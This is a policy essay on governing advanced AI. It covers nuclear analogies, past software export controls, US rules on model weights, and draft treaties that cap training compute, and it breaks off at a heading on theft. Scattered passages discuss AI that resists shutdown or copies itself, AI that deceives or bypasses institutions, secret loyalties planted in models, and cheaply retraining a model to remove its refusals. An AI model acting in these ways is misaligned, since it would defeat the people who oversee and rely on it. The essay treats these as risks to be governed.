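Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the objections of critics who think the two technologies differ too much. Nuclear weapons are a narrow kind of military equipment, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, and a hospital and an army may use the same model. Governments owned early nuclear technology and could trade it away in negotiations, while private companies own most advanced AI and employ people to lobby against limits.

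AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. By 1946, diplomats had seen what the atomic bomb could do to a city, but experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI will be. A government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept inspectors. Zaidi and Dafoe add that once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back, more weapons bring little advantage. This made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits. AI has no obvious point at which a country would feel that it had enough.

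Scher answers that superintelligence would bring no advantage if nobody could control it, because it would kill the people who built it along with everyone else. Leaders who believed this would have a stronger reason to stop than they ever had with nuclear weapons. But only people who already accept the danger will find this argument persuasive, and a leader who thinks his own engineers can control the system still has a strong reason to continue.

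The most damaging objection to the nuclear comparison seems to be that AI models can be copied. Every bomb needs its own plutonium, so a country that controls plutonium controls the number of bombs, but one training run produces a file that people can copy without limit. Hatz notes that even supporters of controls on chips accept that the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Controls on chips would still limit how many copies could run at once, which matters if the danger comes from millions of copies working together, but they would do little to stop a criminal who needs only one copy.

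Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that scholars also learn from the differences. Studying why the Baruch Plan failed can be useful even if nobody wants to copy it, and the plan shows that governments have seriously considered drastic ideas. This argument defends the research well, but it defends less well the politicians who propose an "IAEA for AI" as though the agency's methods would carry over. IAEA inspectors work by weighing material, an approach that could apply to AI chips but not to model weights or ideas.

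The table below gives rough scores for the three things that an AI treaty might control, with plutonium and germs for comparison. Chips come closest to plutonium. Scher estimates that about three factories worldwide make the main processors for AI chips, though he calls this speculative. But chips have far more civilian value than plutonium, so limiting them would cost much more. Research is the hardest to control, because much of it is people thinking, writing code and running small experiments. Scher wants to ban it, but he calls verifying the ban one of the weak points of his plan.

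| | Visibility | Number of suppliers | Civilian value | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | High in large data centres, low in small groups | Very few | Very high | Very hard |
| Model weights | Very low | Few developers, but anyone with a copy can supply more | High | Very easy |
| AI research | Low | Thousands of people in many countries | Very high | Easy once published or leaked |
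| Plutonium | High at declared sites, lower at secret ones | Few | Limited | Impossible |
| Germs | Very low | Many laboratories, and nature | High in medicine | Easy with some training |

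## What happened when governments tried to restrict the export of software?

Software can be copied at almost no cost, so past attempts to stop it crossing borders are the closest precedents for controlling model weights. Governments usually use *export controls*, laws that require a government licence to send listed products abroad. The United States has applied them to encryption, hacking tools and, briefly, AI models. The controls worked fairly well on companies that sold a product from their own premises, but badly once the product had been published.

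### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Armies and spies were once its main users, and American law put encryption software on the same list as tanks and missiles. Anyone who exported it without a licence from the State Department risked prison.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. He was worried about a Senate bill that pressed companies to give the government access to private messages. People who got the program from him posted it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993, but prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging him, and a conviction would not have brought back the copies already abroad.

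The rules also did not cover printed books. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook that contained the source code of several encryption programs, but refused to let him export a floppy disk with the same code. (Source code is the text programmers write, which a computer turns into a working program.) MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program without breaking American law.

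Companies were easier to control. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a weaker version abroad, with keys that had only 40 secret bits, or about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez read a message protected by the export version in eight days by trying the keys one by one on about 120 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys in the American version would have taken the same computers about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long. Lotus, a maker of office software, used 64-bit keys abroad but gave the National Security Agency 24 bits of each key, which left the agency only 40 to guess.

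The controls therefore helped the intelligence agencies somewhat. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for several years a government could break it. But foreign companies met the demand for stronger encryption, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Export-grade encryption also remained in software after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many modern browsers and websites into using it.

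### Is code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and discuss it with other mathematicians. The State Department told him he would need a licence, and he sued in 1995. In 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that the licensing system was an unlawful *prior restraint*, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. A panel of the federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another precisely.

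The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein* to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before it could. The case therefore never settled the question, though people often cite it as if it had. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but left room for the government to restrict it for national security reasons. Karn had already lost in a trial court in 1996.

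President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list at the end of 1996. From January 2000, companies could sell strong encryption to most countries after a single technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuits probably mattered less than foreign competition and the growth of online shopping, which needed strong encryption, though these causes are hard to separate.

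### Hacking tools and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls. Its members include Russia and the United States but not China or Israel. They agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods. The arrangement is not a treaty, so each member writes the lists into its own law and decides which export licences to grant.

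After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and researchers found that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. In December 2013 the members added controls related to *intrusion software*, which they defined as software that is designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections, and that also extracts or changes data or makes the device run instructions from outside. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

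The Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015, and security researchers objected that it would restrict them too, because they do much the same work as attackers. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's software and writes a short program to prove it. Under the proposal, she might have needed a licence to email the program to the company, which would have stayed vulnerable while she waited. Even explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office could have counted as an export. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal risk under Japan's version of the controls.

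The department received more than 260 comments and shelved the proposal. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technical knowledge exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks. The United States adopted the controls in a rule that took effect in March 2022, with broad exceptions for defensive work.

The controls have had some effect on spyware companies. Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan firm, in 2016. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But Italy had previously approved Hacking Team's exports, so the effect of a licence requirement depends on how strictly the government grants licences. Licensing also does not stop software from spreading through leaks. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's files, and criminals were using the company's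 attack methods within days.

### The American rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the first export control written for model weights. The Commerce Department published it five days before President Biden left office. It covered closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporting their weights to any country would require a licence, but companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could hold weights in most of the world without one if they met security conditions. The bureau would normally refuse licences to everyone else, because diverting a model's weights even once could give a terrorist group permanent use of it.

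Foreign customers could still use a model over the internet, because the weights stayed on the company's server. The rule also applied to models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

Open-weight models were exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of none trained above the threshold, and judged that for the time being their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal it. The threshold could therefore only rise, and a company that published a very capable model would have loosened the controls on its rivals' closed ones. If the best open model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the controls on closed models would have started at that figure, twice the original threshold. Anyone could also have trained that open model further,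 using up to a quarter of the operations used to train it originally, without needing a licence to export the result.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that the rule would hold back American innovation and damage relations with other countries. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and formally rescinded it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. No one enforced the control on weights, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

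### Eighteen days in June 2026

The Trump administration later used export law against two AI models in a way the Biden rule had specifically avoided. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. It required a licence before any foreign person, including foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States, could access two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

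The government's concern was apparently a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and argued that rival models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it reported that the letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders had little to weigh against its account.

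Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a power to tell an individual company that it needs a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China. The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving the code, is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

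On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A customer with employees in Canada had already sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. A court may never rule on that argument now that the controls are gone.

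### What American law requires in late 2026

No published American rule now requires an export licence for model weights solely because training used a certain amount of compute. Older controls still apply to particular destinations and uses, such as foreign weapons programmes. The November rule instead restricts chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

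The department has kept the power it used in June, however, and could send another company a similar letter. Under an executive order from the same month, developers also show new models to the government before release. That process is officially voluntary, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework when he wrote in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A company deciding whether to release a model abroad thus has less written law to consult than it had in early 2025 and may face more risk.

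### Are weights more like encryption code or an industrial secret?

One programmer wrote PGP using public mathematics. If the government had stopped him, somebody else would have written a similar program, as hundreds of foreign companies did. By contrast, only a few companies can afford to train a leading AI model. Their income depends on the weights, so both they and the government want to keep the weights secret. In this respect, closed weights are much more like the design of a jet engine than encryption code.

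But a rival that steals the drawings of a jet engine still needs a factory and years of experience to build one. Someone who steals a model's weights can run them immediately on suitable chips and pass them on. A closed model is an industrial secret only until it first leaks. After that, controlling it is about as hard as controlling PGP. The main remaining difference is that the largest models need expensive chips, while anyone could run PGP on a home computer.

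Weights also have a weaker claim to be speech than source code does. A programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, which was central to Bernstein's case, but nobody can learn much about a model by reading its trillion weights. But researchers do study published weights, and a scientist who publishes a model may be sharing a discovery. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech anyway. That seems prudent, since a licence to publish is the kind of prior restraint that Judge Patel struck down.

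The June order shows how much control a government has over a closed model. The government had to write to only one company, no copy was publicly available, and customers reached the model through that company's servers. Anthropic complied the same day, although it thought the order was wrong. If Anthropic had published the weights a week earlier, the order would have achieved almost nothing. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints.

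Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, are more pessimistic and think no American export control will keep the most advanced AI from reaching other countries. The encryption dispute partly supports them, because American law could not restrict foreign programmers, and it cannot make a Chinese developer keep its model's weights private. Tech Policy Press reported that in 2026 some American officials nevertheless suggested restricting Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Such restrictions might keep American companies from using a Chinese model but would not remove it from the internet.

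Export controls on open models would also do little about domestic misuse, as an article in Just Security points out. An American criminal who uses an American model to attack American hospitals has not exported anything. A rule against publishing dangerous weights would have to apply to everyone, including the developer's fellow citizens, and other countries with capable developers would have to adopt it too.

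## What would a treaty limiting the most advanced AI say?

A law that binds only one country's developers leaves developers elsewhere free to build and publish the same models. Campaigners and researchers have therefore proposed treaties on the most advanced AI, though none is in force. The narrowest would forbid a short list of uses, while the most sweeping would stop companies everywhere from training more capable models, perhaps for decades.

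### A list of forbidden uses

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is an open letter run by two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. According to the OECD, a forum of mostly wealthy countries, more than 200 prominent people had signed it when it launched on 22 September 2025. The number has since passed 300. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai.

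Campaigners want governments to agree on *red lines*, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that no country would ever permit. They leave the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats but give examples of what governments could ban, such as handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system, using AI for mass surveillance, or manipulating whole populations with systems more persuasive than human experts. Governments could also ban systems that copy themselves without permission, help people make weapons of mass destruction, or keep running after people have lost control and tried to shut them down.

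Such bans are hard to define. A coding agent that starts ten copies of itself to divide up a task is doing what its user wants, so negotiators would have to decide when copying becomes a violation. A ban on systems that nobody can shut down would need a test, and a model that shuts down in every test may still resist shutdown in real use. The campaign cites the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that rivals can agree on red lines, but the Soviet Union secretly violated that treaty after joining it.

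The letter called on governments to have red lines in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign's own plan for that date was a UN resolution or a statement by willing ministers, which would only start negotiations on a treaty. Governments had not reached an agreement on red lines by early December.

### An agency or a joint laboratory

An international agency would go further by examining particular systems. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for projects above a set level of ability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, restrict how widely companies released a model, and set the level of security required.

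Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) object in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to make a highly advanced AI share human values, so an agency would have no sound standard to apply. If it took the problem seriously, it would have to refuse every application, which would amount to a halt.

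A joint project would replace the competing companies with a single laboratory. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one called MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at all mental tasks.) Its member states would ban the development of advanced AI everywhere else and share the benefits of MAGIC's work. Since the members would no longer be racing one another, the laboratory could spend more time on safety. But it would still be trying to build a dangerous system, and whoever controlled the laboratory would control the only such system.

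A campaign group called the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants a global organisation to control the most dangerous AI research, much as the 1946 Baruch Plan would have controlled uranium. To avoid the old dispute over vetoes, the group proposes that willing states call an assembly to draft the treaty by vote, so that no single government can block it. The United States and China would have little reason to accept a treaty on which smaller countries could outvote them.

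### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, published a statement of a few lines calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely, and until the public strongly supported building it.

Scher and his co-authors have written the fullest draft of such a ban. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. They released the draft in November 2025 and published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without involving other countries, the next country might catch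 up in a couple of years. Their draft therefore starts with those two governments and asks them to bring in other countries.

Article I forbids each party to develop superintelligence or let anyone in its territory do so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce such an AI, parties must also forbid activities that "materially advance toward" it. No inspector could safely test whether an AI has this capability, so Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A company that exceeded the limits to improve a translation program could not defend itself by proving that this was its only aim.

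### What the training limits would allow

Article IV sets the limits in FLOP.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with advance approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start at a hundredth of the compute threshold for California's duties. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, was trained with about three times the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit below what the leading models of the time used, to leave a safety margin in case training methods improved.

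The limit on further training is lower because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. A treaty could not stop people from running those models, but it could try to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

The draft would let people keep small groups of chips without monitoring, up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. To see whether the owner of such a group could cheat, one can calculate how long a forbidden run would take:

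time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. An H100's top speed is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40 per cent utilisation, 16 of them perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵, operations per second. At that rate, they would take about 156 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where approval becomes necessary.

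Scher and colleagues more cautiously assume that the chips use a less precise number format that doubles their speed, and achieve 50 per cent utilisation. They would then reach the banned level in two years and the monitored level in 7.3 days. A model that took two years to train would still be out of date by the end, so the limits on chips and on new training are fairly consistent with each other.

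The limit on further training fits less well. The same 16 chips could train an existing model with another 10²³ FLOP in about six months under the first set of assumptions, or 73 days under the second. The draft would prohibit this, but nobody would be monitoring the chips.

Large data centres could break the treaty's limit quickly. The data centre in the earlier examples, working at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. A government that expelled the inspectors could therefore finish a banned run before the other parties had met to discuss it, though a run large enough to produce superintelligence would presumably take far longer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If the parties destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a party that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the use of today's AI in the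 meantime.

### Chips and research

Under Article V, each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips above the 16-chip limit and place it in a declared, monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, but a small company might have to move its machines into someone else's building and use them remotely, as many companies already do with rented computers.

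The deadline looks unrealistic by the draft's own timetable. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring the largest sites on the first day and groups of more than 100 chips by day 100, but to need two years to find the smallest ones. Most countries would therefore be in breach of Article V after four months, unless negotiators wrote the slower timetable into the treaty.

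Chip factories could keep operating under monitoring. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to countries outside the agreement. This would give countries a reason to join, as the trade rules of the ozone treaty did.

The research limits in Article VIII would probably be the most controversial part of the draft. Developers can make models more capable with better methods as well as with more compute, so a limit on compute alone would not hold for long. Parties would have to restrict four kinds of work:

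- methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training a model across many scattered sites, or for evading the compute limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A new international body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the work. The draft permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, as long as it does not advance AI's general abilities. This distinction would be hard to apply, because a better way to train a model on medical scans may also be a better way to train any model.

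Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even at a private company. In 1979, the US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the secrecy rule violates free speech. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same problem of prior restraint as the encryption rules did and would affect far more people than nuclear secrecy does.

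### Who would make the decisions

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for a worldwide halt. The book's website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets the same compute limits and 16-chip limit. The book had suggested eight chips as a clearly safe number. The two drafts differ mainly in who holds power.

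| | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| How the council decides | By consensus, with a veto for each member | Mostly by majority |
| Role of other parties | They may attend some debates and make recommendations | Each has a vote in a conference that sets policy and the budget |
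| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | Approved automatically if the agency has not replied or asked for more time within 30 days |
| Restricted research | Work that would significantly advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine checks | Any improvement in the most advanced models or their efficiency, and all work on alternatives to machine learning |
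| Amending the treaty | The council agrees | No party objects |

The two-country version is more likely to attract the United States and China, because neither could be outvoted. It would appeal much less to India or France, which would give up the right to build advanced AI under rules they could not amend. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow if other powerful states demand seats.

The vetoes would also weaken the inspections. Each draft lets a party request a short-notice search of a suspected site, but in the version by Scher and colleagues the whole council must agree, so China or the United States could block a search on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. The two countries would still run their own intelligence operations to check on each other.

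Both drafts let the limits change without a new round of ratification. In an emergency, the new body's director-general could lower a compute limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

A state could leave on twelve months' notice but would first have to give up its large groups of chips. Article XII of each draft authorises sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, including states that never joined.

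### Ordinary use, and a path in stages

Most people could keep using AI such as chatbots and coding assistants in their daily lives, because companies could keep running the models they had when the treaty took effect. Researchers could train small models freely. The new body could permit larger training runs, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for self-driving cars, medicine and safety tests.

But existing models would slowly become outdated. A company could supply its model with recent facts, or train it on some new material within the limit of 10²³ FLOP, but could not replace it with a better one.

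Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They describe a possible path beginning with a joint American and Chinese declaration against banned uses of AI, including a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with it. The two governments would then open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other before large training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits and test ways to check them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against starting with smaller steps, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

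Nuclear inspections also grew in stages, but that took decades. If superintelligence is only a few years away, as MIRI fears, governments may still only be exchanging reports when the limits are needed.

### What the halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up the benefits of more capable AI, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and could expose companies' and governments' secrets to inspectors. The plan would also surrender the American lead, because American companies have stayed ahead partly by using more chips than anyone else, and that advantage would matter much less if every country had to stop at the same limit.

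Scher and colleagues also concede that governments could abuse their plan. Officials would know where the important chips were and what they were being used for. They would keep track of where certain scientists worked, and could question those scientists about their research. The draft on the book's website would also let monitors follow the scientists' whereabouts, a power that Scher and colleagues left out.

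They reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. This comparison is fair for someone who thinks such a system is likely to be built soon, but for someone who doubts that, the treaty would definitely bring surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

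The case for accepting these drawbacks depends on how likely the disaster is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. But this uncertainty doesn't make the risk small, because a government that distrusts the figure of 10 per cent has no better evidence for 0.1 per cent.

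### Could governments wait, or pause briefly?

Scher and colleagues argue against the less burdensome plan of waiting for clearer signs of danger and stopping then, because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model. They also argue that a late halt would have to be much more intrusive. Once a model can do AI research by itself, limits on training are no longer enough, because people could use the model to find cheaper ways of building the next one. Inspectors would then have to watch how people used existing models.

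In August 2025, the treaty's drafters judged that models were not yet capable enough for their use in AI research to matter much. That judgement is now out of date, since AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research. The draft may therefore already need the controls on everyday use that they hoped to avoid.

Some AI companies hope a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could work out how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because the early systems might not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones might be dangerous themselves. They accept that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty without an end date, because governments could always lift a long halt early.

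The most common objection is that no government would sign. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide to the draft, answers that many policies lack political support until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it. The Baruch Plan only partly supports this, because the shock of Hiroshima led the United States to propose the plan but did not persuade the Soviet Union to accept it.

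### Is resilience the better defence?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree with the priorities behind a halt. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think human institutions will determine how fast the transformation happens. For example, AI might find a promising drug in a day, but the clinical trials would still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without acting as a separate species.

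Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics both wrongly expect superintelligence to overcome every practical obstacle. They say the most neglected defence is *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. In the hospital case described earlier, resilience would mean billing systems without known flaws, backups that the gang could not reach, and staff who could work on paper for a week. These measures would help whichever model the gang used. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for defences that do not depend on keeping AI from people who would misuse it.

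Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, will always be much cheaper than defending against them. Even where defences eventually succeed, attackers may have a dangerous head start. For example, AI might become able to break into power stations before engineers have used it to repair the stations' software. Scher and colleagues also think superintelligence could invent weapons that nobody has thought to defend against.

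The disagreement is largely about whether an AI system could get around the institutions that slow everyone else down. People will have time to notice problems and respond if it has to work through laboratories, regulators and banks, but backups will not help much if it can deceive or bypass those institutions. Kapoor and colleagues found some evidence for slower progress when they had AI agents carry out open-ended research and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. But they tested only what the agents could do at the time, and both sides expect the agents to improve.

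Governments can pursue both a treaty and resilience. Scher and colleagues include stronger infrastructure in their own plan, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. Resilience has the practical advantage that a hospital can start on its backups tomorrow without China's consent. But it is much weaker protection against losing control of AI, because nobody knows what a society would need to withstand a hostile superintelligence.

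### How much would these proposals do about corruption and misuse?

The red lines campaign deals mainly with misuse. Its examples include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, child abuse images and mass manipulation, most of which would be wrong even if no one ever built superintelligence. None of its examples covers corruption, so a treaty based on them would not forbid a government from poisoning a rival's training data, or an executive from building a secret loyalty into a model.

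An international agency could do more about corruption if it set security standards, as OpenAI's leaders suggested. A joint laboratory would give thieves and saboteurs fewer places to attack, but a successful attack would be much worse. An insider who gave the laboratory's model a secret loyalty would corrupt the only advanced AI in the world. Staff from rival countries might watch one another closely enough to prevent this, although each would also have a motive to try it.

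The halt would help most against loss of control and least against the misuse of existing models. The compute limits apply only to training, so they would not cover someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen. They also would not stop a criminal from retraining a model to remove its refusals. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each *token*, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Retraining a model of 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a thousandth of the amount that needs approval. The 16 unmonitored chips would finish in about 16 minutes.

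The same chips could run the stolen model in the hospital case. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. But the treaty would prevent the gang from ever stealing a much more capable successor. Likewise, the company in Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical case probably could not have legally trained its next coding agent, so the Chinese officers would have had no new model to poison.

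However, the inspections could create new opportunities for theft. Under Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer with an approved training run must give the new international body copies of the model on request. Article X requires that body to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. But under Article XIII, no party may access a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. Negotiators would have to resolve this contradiction, because a government that received a rival's model could study it for weaknesses or retrain it for its own purposes.

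## Why are models that can be copied and modified hard to bring under rules?

The compute limits in Scher and colleagues' draft would do nothing about models that people have already downloaded. National laws have a similar gap because they place duties on developers, who can carry out an order only while they control every copy.

### A release cannot be recalled

A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model after publishing the weights can only offer a safer version and hope people choose it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities.

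Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has about 3 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 3,000 gigabytes, the memory of about 38 H100 chips. But a criminal can rent chips cheaply. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network would cost $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that got further. Models small enough for the chips in home computers also catch up with the best AI within a year, according to an August 2025 finding on *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI.

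### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

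The gap in hacking ability seems to be longer. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. AISI had earlier found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February.

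| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Average of the best since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

The tests differ, so small differences between the rows mean little. The figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so open models are probably further behind the best existing AI than the figures show.

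A restriction on a closed model therefore tends to delay access to similar abilities only by months. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a final order against a dangerous model would have lasted 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it, and by then an open model of similar general ability might be available. An American ban on publishing weights would cause even less delay, because the most capable open models are Chinese. People could have downloaded a better model even if Amazon had never published Ergo.

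A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. Companies need time to repair flaws that a new model can find, and users need time to install the repairs. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

### Theft and distillation

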